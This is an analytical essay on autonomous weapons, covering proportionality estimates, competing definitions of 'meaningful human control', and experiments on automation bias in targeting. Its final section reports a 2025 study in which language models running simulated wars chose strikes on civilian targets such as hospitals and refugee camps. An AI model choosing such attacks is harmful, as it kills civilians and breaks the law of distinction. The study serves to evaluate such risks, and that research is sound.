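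The article takes a harder line on surrender than the ICRC. Fighters must clearly express their intention to surrender, and the article maintains that machines can recognise patterns such as raised hands. Where fighters wear no uniform, it suggests that a weapon hold fire until someone commits a visible hostile act. This rule would cover a gunman shooting from the mosque's window but, as the article acknowledges, it would miss a lookout with a mobile phone, whom a cautious program would treat as a civilian.

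The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a related argument that machines could show more restraint than soldiers. A soldier who hesitates in front of an armed figure may die, so he has a reason to shoot early. A robot has no life to protect, so its makers can program it to wait even if it is likely to be destroyed. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. These are serious advantages, because frightened and angry soldiers do kill civilians.

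At the mosque, though, a remotely operated drone already removes much of the danger to the person deciding. Its operator can also wait, though she may still be tired, angry or under pressure from the platoon. The robot has no self-interest, but its owners may be impatient. The platoon is still in danger, and a commander who wants quick results can set the required confidence low. Arkin's argument shows that machines could be more restrained than soldiers if an army chooses to make them so. Experiments are needed to find out how people and machines actually compare.

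### Whether a program can judge proportionality

A computer can already do part of the work. Suppose a program divides the thirty people in the courtyard into three groups by their distance from the window. A missile would kill each of the nearest eight with a probability of 0.9, each of the next ten with a probability of 0.3, and each of the other twelve with a probability of 0.05. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of deaths is then

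(8 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.3) + (12 × 0.05) = 10.8.

If people move, the program can update the figure within seconds, probably faster and more accurately than an officer could.

To turn this forecast into a decision, the program also needs a ceiling, the largest expected number of deaths that would not be excessive. No treaty sets one, and the article about the command centre assumes twenty. Bruun and colleagues report that some states and experts see no legal obstacle to programming weapons to compute elements of civilian harm and military advantage. Other participants in their workshop pointed out that users would first have to put numbers on how much they value different factors.

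Suppose the commander sets the ceiling at twelve if the gunmen have trapped a platoon and at two if they haven't. At two o'clock the platoon is trapped and the expected toll of 10.8 is below the ceiling, so the program allows the strike. At ten past, the platoon escapes and the ceiling drops to two, although nothing at the mosque has changed. A drone that watched the mosque perfectly but received no news of the platoon would still attack.

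A link to the platoon's radio could fix that problem, but others would remain. The gunmen might be about to fire on a hospital, or a ceasefire might be due in ten minutes. The strike might cut the water supply to a clinic, and the ICRC says attackers must count such indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. States also disagree about whether to weigh the advantage of the single strike or of the larger attack it belongs to. The commander could add a rule for each problem she thought of, but the program would then be applying judgements she had made earlier about situations she had imagined.

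Her earlier judgement may be good enough for a missile defence system far out at sea, because few relevant facts are likely to change, but it is not good enough for the mosque. A program could still be useful there by holding fire whenever the expected deaths exceeded the ceiling. If they were below the ceiling, the program should pass the decision to an officer rather than attack.

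## What "meaningful human control" requires

A program that passes the decision to an officer protects the people in the courtyard only if she is able to judge whether to attack. She may get live video and ten minutes, or only a red outline on a screen and ten seconds. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for what she lacks in the second case, but they disagree about what it requires.

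### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had told Parliament that weapons "will always be under human control", but a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors, and said this could be legal.

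Somebody always sets an autonomous weapon's mission, so a government could claim human control over almost any such weapon. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out that claim, and asked for control "over individual attacks". The operator and planners must know about the target area, why a person or system suggested the target, the purpose of the mission, and what the weapon will do there. The operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

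Others soon dropped "over individual attacks" from the phrase. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that "meaningful human control" could then mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. An army that can switch off a drone has some control over the weapon, but it controls an attack on a mosque only if someone considers that attack.

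Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how people already use weapons. A fighter pilot may have seconds to fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. They also distinguish two views of meaningful human control. In the first, it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. In the second, it is a separate legal requirement, so a weapon that satisfied every existing rule could still be unlawful. Supporters of the second view have to explain what the existing rules miss, and Horowitz and Scharre list three candidates: a malfunction for which nobody is accountable, the loss of human moral responsibility, and a failure that spreads across many targets.

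Roff wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) with Moyes, who ran Article 36, for delegates at the Geneva talks. It is the most demanding of the three papers. They want someone at the tactical level to judge each attack, so a general's approval of a campaign is not enough. Under their standard, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

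| | Operator | Weapon | Chain of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Knows the target, setting, aims and effects; starts the attack by a positive action | Does not carry out several attacks that each need fresh thought | Planners have the same information and answer for the outcome |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Makes a conscious decision, with enough information to ensure that it is lawful | Designers and testers make sure people can control it | Trains operators; commanders stay legally accountable |
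| Roff and Moyes | Understands the aim, the technology and the setting; acts while the information is still relevant | Predictable, reliable and transparent; someone or something can intervene in time | Judges and orders each attack at the tactical level; accountability also reaches the wider organisation |

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a fuller theory of meaningful human control, which Wood (2026) summarises and then criticises. Their theory builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control what happens if the mechanism producing it responds to reasons and is in some sense their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions.

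The first requirement is tracking, which means the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. The second is tracing, which means it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

One way to test tracking is to change a relevant fact and ask whether the weapon's behaviour would change. A drone sent to circle the district and attack any firing position holds fire if the gunmen in the mosque stop shooting, so it tracks that reason for attacking. It tracks a growing crowd only if its software counts people and uses the count. It does not track the trapped platoon's escape, because its sensors cannot detect it.

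If the drone had to wait for approval from an officer in radio contact with the platoon, the drone and the officer together would respond to the escape. Tracking can therefore come from the people around a machine as well as from its software.

Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. An engineer may know that the software sometimes mistakes sunlight on glass for gunfire, but have never heard of this mosque. The commander may know the mosque and its prayer times, but believe that the drone reliably recognises gunfire. Neither understands how the drone will behave there. Better training for the commander could fix that.

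A weapon can meet either condition without the other. If the commander knows that the drone will not respond to the platoon's escape and launches it anyway, the strike can be traced to her but does not track the relevant reasons. If the software happened to respond to all the right facts but nobody understood how, it would meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to everything morally relevant around them. Wood replies with the example of a thermostat he has set to keep his office at 72°F. If a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. If he leaves the setting alone, he still controls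 the thermostat but uses it inconsiderately. Similarly, someone who fires a gun into the air controls the gun but uses it with criminal negligence. Wood adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

Wood is right that a grenade is not out of control just because it cannot respond to reasons. But little can change before a grenade explodes, whereas a drone may circle for an hour. Wood accepts that longer intervals call for more precautions, and he would presumably call a reckless launch over the town negligent rather than uncontrolled. The distinction makes no difference to the thirty people in the courtyard, but it matters for drafting a treaty. A duty to use weapons carefully would let each commander decide whether to send the drone over a town. A tracking requirement would forbid that use unless someone stayed in contact with the drone and could respond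 to what it missed.

### Limits set before launch

Wood proposes controlling an autonomous weapon through limits that people set in advance. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules that the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

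Some limits come from the hardware. A drone with a single grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Commanders can also limit where and when a weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy vehicles. They could also require several sensors to agree before it fires, or program it not to attack anything with certain markings.

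At the mosque these limits vary in usefulness:

- Restricting the target type to tanks would protect the building, but not a crowd beside a tank.
- Excluding the mosque and the streets around it from the search area would give the best protection.
- A one-hour limit on the flight would be far too long, since the courtyard can fill within five minutes.
- Allowing only one engagement would prevent a series of mistakes, but the first could still kill eleven people.

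Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), call this approach "boxed autonomy" and think it is rarely enough. They accept it when the box is tight enough that the human decision clearly covers every target. Someone who fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets if the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. They are more doubtful about Brimstone, a British missile that could search a designated area for targets. By their account, an early version that worked only in this autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. The request shows that even a military user with good reason to want the missile found the box too loose for that war, though it doesn't show that boxed autonomy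 is always wrong.

### Control that varies with the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject any single standard for all weapons. They think the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan a mission, is too permissive for targets that appear unexpectedly. A strict rule for every weapon would be too restrictive, because it could ban defences that shoot down incoming rockets. They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

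| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can abort | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles against incoming shells and rockets |
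| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

When four gunmen open fire from the mosque, the target is unplanned, civilians are present and the drone is circling. Each of these facts points to level 1 or 2. If the gunmen had used the mosque for weeks and staff had planned the strike, level 3 might be enough. An officer would then confirm that nothing important had changed, which at a mosque would be a large part of the decision.

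This scheme explains why the same army can let a missile interceptor fire by itself but forbid a drone from doing so over a town. Its weak point is the classification. A commander could call a drone defensive because it protects a platoon, and claim level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states agree internationally on each exception and tie it to specific weapons and uses, which would make such a claim harder to justify.

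### Control spread over many people

The researcher Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate focuses too much on the operator. Her 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons*, which does not represent the organisation's position, describes an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, staff approved the target after intelligence and legal checks, and estimated a low risk to civilians. The pilot flies to the right area, the computer suggests when to release the GPS-guided bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

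If meaningful control must be exercised by the person who releases the weapon, this ordinary strike from a crewed aircraft may not meet the standard. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the targeting process, and that it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Roff has since taken a similarly broad view, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that human control consists of the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

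Ekelhof's account is convincing as a description of military practice but riskier as a standard. An army could point to fifty people who each did something and still be unable to name one who knew that the courtyard was full. The compound in her example was unlikely to change between approval and impact, so the pilot could rely on what the planners knew. At the mosque, the decisive facts may change after the planners' last check. Someone who learns of the change must still be able to stop the strike or be in live contact with a person who can.

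### A checklist for one strike

These proposals can be reduced to five questions about a particular strike. An officer would need good answers to all of them before approving a missile through the mosque's window.

1. What does she know? She should know that the shots come from this building, why the software flagged it and what mistakes that software tends to make. She also needs to know who is nearby, what the missile would do to them, what stopping the gunmen would achieve now, and whether there is another way to achieve it.
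2. How long does she have? She needs enough time to check every fact that could change her answer.
3. Can she refuse? The drone must not fire if she says no or says nothing, and refusing must not be harder for her than approving.
4. Can she stop the attack after approving it? If she cannot, someone else who is still watching must be able to.
5. Who answers for it? The army should be able to name that person before the strike. It should also keep a record of what each person saw and decided.

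The answer to the second question depends on how long her checks take. In an invented example, she needs 60 seconds to call the platoon, 40 to review the video behind the alert, 30 to compare a smaller missile and 30 to scan the courtyard, for a total of 160 seconds. The order of the checks also matters. With a missile flight time of 20 seconds, her picture of the crowd will be two and a half minutes old at impact if she scans the courtyard first, but only 20 seconds old if she scans it last.

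The person deciding whether to attack may have less time to check the target when soldiers are about to be killed, and the law requires only feasible checks. But if her deadline is short because more alerts are waiting, the army chose that deadline and can change it.

The answers can come from more than one person. In Ekelhof's example, the planners could answer the first question and the pilot could still decline to release the bombs. Sharing the work causes the most trouble for accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that after an unlawful strike the commander, engineers and programmers could each plead a limited role, and that prosecutors might be unable to prove intent or knowledge against any of them. Naming someone as responsible in advance helps only if that person also has the information and power to prevent the harm.

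### How pressing "approve" can fail

At 2:12, an officer's screen shows the mosque's window outlined in red, with a 97 per cent match for hostile fire and an estimate of eleven civilian deaths. A timer gives her fifteen seconds, and she presses "approve".

The program made its estimate at 2:03, before people leaving prayers raised the number in the courtyard from thirty to eighty. The platoon escaped at 2:10, but nobody told the operator. She could have rejected the strike, but her unit requires a written explanation for every rejection and none for an approval. The missile accepts no commands after launch. The log contains her name and the exact time she pressed the button.

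She was in the loop in the usual sense, since nothing would have happened without her. Yet she fails the first two questions outright, her freedom to refuse was doubtful, and nobody could stop the missile. The army can name an officer to answer for the strike, but that officer could not have known what was wrong with it. Roff and Moyes had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that pressing a button in response to a computer, without awareness, is not control in any substantive sense.

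Wood, who defends autonomous weapons against the charge that nobody controls them, is more critical of software that advises people. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if its user decides what to attack, understands the weapon's limits and uses it to carry out that decision. Advisory software can become "will-offloading" if it gives its answer first and the person adopts that answer instead of exercising judgement. On this view, a commander who carefully restricts an autonomous drone may have more control than an officer who approves recommendations all day.

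The comparison somewhat favours the commander, since she could launch the drone with the manufacturer's default settings and the officer could question every alert. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether an adviser improves or replaces a person's judgement, and experiments have measured how readily people defer to machines. Even so, his argument is a useful challenge to the assumption that human approval makes a system safer than an autonomous one.

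Article 36 has moved toward a similar position on advisory software, though not on autonomous weapons. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI systems to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They argue that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. A halt would go much further than the checklist, which allows software to recommend the mosque if an officer can properly examine the recommendation.

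### Whether the phrase is too vague

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in the Geneva talks. Some people take "meaningful human control" to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who writes targeting code years earlier exercises part of the control. He also finds the term too passive, since an army could install an off switch that nobody ever touches and claim to have met the requirement.

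He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and aware of her own biases and tiredness. An interface could require her to confirm from another source that no civilians are near the target before she can approve an attack. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether she paid attention and whether she trusted the machine uncritically.

Roff and Moyes had already answered the charge of vagueness. They wrote that "meaningful" mainly marks work that governments still have to do, which is to set out which kinds of control are necessary. That was a good answer in 2016, but it gets weaker each year that governments leave the work undone. Vagueness alone does not make the term useless, however. Commanders have to apply the proportionality rule even though it depends on the word "excessive", which no treaty defines.

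Requiring "mindful" control would improve the interface in the last example, and the required cross-check might have revealed the crowd. But "mindful" mostly describes the operator's state of mind. An officer can be fully attentive to an estimate that is nine minutes old, and however attentive she is, she cannot recall a missile that accepts no commands. An investigator would also find it hard to establish months later how attentive she was, but could check records of how long she had and what was on her screen.

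### Whether it demands the wrong thing

Wood objects that some versions of "meaningful human control" are a "ban in disguise". If a person must directly control every attack as it happens, no weapon can operate without human oversight, whatever its record or setting. He argues that this would rule out missile defences that have been in use for decades. It might also rule out an ordinary weapon that scatters several warheads, if each warhead's strike counts as an attack.

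The last part is unfair to Article 36, which accepts in its 2013 paper that one attack may include several target objects. Roff and Moyes say the same, and they allow another system to intervene where people are too slow. Article 36 also disguises little, because its paper openly calls for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Wood's point about missile defence is stronger, because a ship's defences may have to stop one missile after another, and requiring a separate human order for each would defeat their purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive systems deals with this better than a uniform rule would.

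Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large an "attack" can be. Wood argues that in law the term can cover a larger concerted effort. If so, a two-hour search of the district for firing positions might count as one attack, controlled by a single decision at launch. Roff and Moyes foresaw this argument and objected that the wider an attack becomes, the less a commander can know about what she is deciding. Their objection is persuasive for the mosque, because an officer who approves an attack on a column of tanks knows roughly what the weapon will hit, but one who approves an attack on "the district" may not know that the mosque is in use.

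### "Judgement" or "control"

American officials prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from Directive 3000.09, to "meaningful human control". Scharre (2017) told delegates in Geneva that the term mattered less than understanding why people should be involved in the use of force. Most of the proposals ask for some judgment and some control, but the choice of word can lead to different results.

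Judgement means assessing a situation and deciding what to do, while control is the power to determine what happens. A commander who studies a district carefully and then releases a drone that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but no longer has control. An operator who can abort the strike at any moment, but sees only a red outline and a percentage, has some control and almost no basis for judgement.

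A treaty that required only judgement might therefore permit the commander's drone, if she had thought carefully enough before launching it. One that required only control might permit the operator's arrangement because it includes an abort button. Guyot and Moyes now ask for "meaningful human judgement, control and accountability", which would address both cases.

The Geneva drafts combine the first two in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that negotiators switched to this phrase because some states found "meaningful human control" too political, but he doesn't think they abandoned the idea. "Context-appropriate" fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that control should vary with the setting, but the drafts have nothing like their table of levels, so the term is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate".

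## Experiments on human and machine judgement

Every standard of human control assumes that an officer with the facts, enough time and the power to refuse will judge reasonably well. Experimenters can test parts of that assumption by giving many people the same strike to assess and comparing their answers, or by giving people worthless advice and counting how often they follow it. They can also put a language model in the commander's place and record what it attacks.

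### How far experts agree on "excessive"

In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how people apply the proportionality rule by presenting two wartime scenarios and asking how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. According to an article by the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University (CFHU), the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens.

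The researchers judged reliability in three ways: whether the experts' answers converged, changed when a relevant fact changed, and resisted bias. The academics and officers did well on the second test and understood the rule in the abstract, unlike the laypeople. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan told CFHU that people can respond to the right facts and still disagree so much because the rule works like a multiplication with a missing number. An officer judges the military value of a strike, then multiplies it by a coefficient to get the largest number of civilian deaths she would accept. The coefficient is the missing number, and the experts the researchers had hoped would supply it couldn't.

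Suppose three officers consider the missile strike on the mosque that would kill eleven civilians. All three think that stopping the gunmen is worth 2 units if the platoon is safe and 5 if it is trapped. They differ only in how many deaths they would accept per unit. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Officer | Deaths accepted per unit of value | Limit if the platoon is safe | Limit if the platoon is trapped |
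|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Each officer raises her limit when the platoon is trapped, so each responds to the right fact. But A would refuse the strike in both situations, B would approve it only if the platoon is trapped, and C would approve it in both, so whether the people in the courtyard live could depend on which officer is on duty.

The table also suggests that disagreement about limits can overstate disagreement about actual strikes. B's and C's limits for a trapped platoon are 15 and 50, but both would approve a strike that kills eleven, and all three would reject one that kills sixty. A commander has to approve or reject a particular strike, not name the highest death toll she would accept. Disagreement matters most when the death toll falls in the wide range between the limits, as it often will in a strike on a crowd used as cover.

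The degree of agreement also differed considerably between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. CFHU presents that result partly as a reply to criticism of Israel, but answers to two hypothetical cases are weak evidence of what either army does in a war. Officers filling in a questionnaire are not under pressure from a trapped platoon calling on the radio or a superior waiting for results.

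The findings weaken the argument that a person should decide because people know what "excessive" means, but they don't favour a machine either. A program could apply the same coefficient every day, but somebody would have to choose it, and the experts could not agree on one. If an army chose C's, its drones would be consistent but would approve strikes that A and B reject. An army could also train software on past approvals, but the software would copy the judgement of whichever officers were on duty.

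Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, told CFHU that the law should therefore focus on the process before an attack and on investigation afterwards. This makes sense, because officers who can't agree on a number can still agree to look for a smaller missile, check the courtyard again or wait twenty minutes. But process cannot replace judgement entirely, because these officers will still disagree once the staff have found the smallest suitable missile and can't wait any longer.

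*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, treats the disagreement as a serious reason to doubt that experts can give practical guidance on the rule. It proposes viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character and care of a good person rather than by a formula. This approach could help to condemn a commander who never thought about the crowd. It would be less useful for choosing between A and B, who may both be conscientious, and it would not give a programmer a limit to enter.

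Requiring several officers to decide together would make the decision depend less on who is on duty, since a group is less likely than one person to have an extreme limit. If A, B and C voted, the result would always match B's decision. This would make decisions more predictable, but B could still be wrong, and officers would rarely have time to decide together once the shooting had started.

### Advice on aircraft, in nine countries

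To measure how well people use advice, experimenters need a task with a right answer, and proportionality judgements have no agreed answer. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) cites these accidents as an example of combined human and machine failure, because established practice also favoured the automated settings.

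They had released the results of their own experiment as a preprint by June 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot than have now. The experiment covered about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only city dwellers.

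The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned which features to look for and did five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback.
2. They then did ten rounds with partly or completely obscured features and seven or ten seconds to answer.
3. After most answers, they received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.
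4. They could keep their answer or switch. The researchers had randomised whether the suggestion was right.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. This figure understates the adviser's influence because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to switch. If the suggestions were right half of the time, as the design implies, they would have matched a participant's answer about half of the time, however accurate the participant was. If nearly all the switches followed a disagreement, participants switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

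Someone who has misidentified an aircraft should switch her answer when a good adviser corrects her, and the 23 per cent includes those cases. A high switching rate therefore shows that advice influences people, but it doesn't show that they trust it too much.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on its advice. They combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that the probability of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident and trust it too readily, and people who know a lot can see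 its limits.

The upper end of that curve is less certain than the rest. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest recorded score was 0.86, so the fall at the top depends on relatively few people. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Still, the result is a warning for armies, because a two-hour course on the targeting software might move an officer from the wary group to the overconfident one.

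More knowledge of AI may also have helped people switch at the right times. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of consequential switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

The description of the adviser made surprisingly little difference. Calling the AI extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by less than two percentage points on average, and the effect was about the same for the human analyst. People who already trusted AI paid more attention to the description than people who didn't. If this holds for officers, an on-screen note about how thoroughly the software was tested will do little to stop them relying on a weak system.

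Advice from people influenced participants in a similar way. When the adviser was well trained, participants switched their answers most often for the human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be deference to advice in general, and an officer who took advice from a confident sergeant instead of targeting software might not be much more critical of it.

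Horowitz and Kahn's own results cast doubt on their argument that the general public is a fair substitute for military personnel here. They reason that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they see no reason to expect the two groups to differ. But people who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched their answers on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. If experience and skill change how people use advice, trained operators who work with the same system every day should differ from the public. The survey cannot establish whether operators would be better at catching errors or merely more used to accepting the machine's answers.

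### Random advice about whom to kill

The aircraft task ended with an identification. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) also asked people whether to fire, first with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online.

Each participant directed a simulated drone to twelve destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another, for about two-thirds of a second each. Four had a mark for enemies and four had a mark for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked for enemies or allies and state how confident she was.

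A robot then gave its opinion. It told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. It could not actually process the images, and it agreed with participants in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the right answer. Participants then chose again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

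| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

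Worthless advice did harm because people who were mostly right had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. If a student is right in 72 of 100 rounds in which the robot disagrees with her, and she reverses 58 per cent of her answers at random, she loses about 42 correct answers and fixes about 16 mistakes, which leaves 46 right. The real students ended with about 54 right because they were more willing to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Across the whole task, the loss was about half as large as in the rounds with disagreement, since the robot's agreement changed almost nothing.

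The online group's figures are less consistent. With 65 per cent right at first and 67 per cent of answers reversed, the same calculation leaves about 45 per cent right. Final accuracy should have been higher than that, because these participants also reversed more readily when wrong, but the reported figure is 41 per cent. Perhaps their first answers were more accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed than they were overall. The discrepancy doesn't affect the high reversal rate, but the exact size of the online group's loss in accuracy deserves less weight.

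### Whether the participants were foolish

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, which is correct given the robot's real performance. But it is harder to say that each participant was unreasonable, because average confidence in the first answers was only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible to adopt a colleague's answer when you disagree if you think she is better at the task than you are.

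The participants also had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. Suppose a student is right 72 per cent of the time and a good robot would be right 90 per cent of the time. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is

(0.72 × 0.90) + (0.28 × 0.10) = 0.676,

or about eight rounds in twelve. The real robot agreed in six. Nobody could reliably tell a good robot from a useless one by a difference of two rounds. A participant who thought that her own answers were no better than coin tosses would have learned nothing from the pattern, because even a perfect robot would agree with a coin toss half of the time.

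An officer at a targeting screen can be in the same position. She approves or rejects an alert about the mosque and may never learn whether anyone was firing from it. To know when to distrust the software, she needs outside evidence of how often it errs in places like this one. Her army could include practice alerts, whose answers are known, among the real ones so that operators learn how accurate the software and their own judgements are.

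The students' confidence did not show whether they were right, either. Those who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed, though its agreement contained no information, and about nine points less confident when it disagreed. After a bad strike, an investigator might read that the officer had been "very confident" because the software's assessment matched her own. Her confidence would be little evidence that she was right if the software's output was no better than a guess, or if both assessments relied on the same unclear video.

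The robot's appearance mattered much less than its advice. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence on the students' choices than the same robot on a screen. Online, people reversed their choices 67.9 per cent of the time with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1 per cent of the time with a machine that only displayed its answers in a text box during the task. The text box is the closest of these to real targeting software, and making that software look less human would apparently do little to reduce its influence.

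More reassuringly, participants who had first seen allies were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, even though the instructions had warned that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. An officer who has seen worshippers in the courtyard may therefore be harder to persuade than one who has seen gunmen, although most participants were fairly easy to persuade in either direction.

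Having officers make up their minds before they see the software's recommendation is probably not enough to prevent overtrust, unless they can also get new information, such as from a second camera or a call to the platoon. Holbrook and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them abandoned it when challenged. Holbrook and colleagues discuss answering first as a remedy, and cite work in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals by making people think more analytically. They also suggest showing people advice only if they ask for it.

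The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine. It had no military sample and, as Holbrook and colleagues stress, the task did not resemble real target identification. It tested memory for a briefly shown mark. An officer watching live video of a mosque can usually zoom in, replay the recording or ask someone else, but the participants could not. The high reversal rates are best read as a warning about what happens when people are unsure and can consult only the machine.

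### Language models as commanders

The people in these experiments always made the final decision. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, run simulated wars without people. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google DeepMind's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 because these companies had contracts with the US Department of Defense. All three have since released newer models, so the results show how one generation behaved.

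Each simulation had six invented countries in an air war, all run by copies of the same model. In each of fourteen turns, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of thirty, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Another prompt summarised the consequences and started the next turn. Each model went through thirty simulations, with the crisis set in the South China Sea in ten, Eastern Europe in ten and the Middle East in ten.

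The list included five civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Choosing any of them broke the rule of distinction. Another five were dual-use and could be lawful targets in some circumstances: a bridge, a telecommunications hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
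| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Civilian strikes as a share of civilian and dual-use strikes (calculated) | 17% | 8% | 6% |

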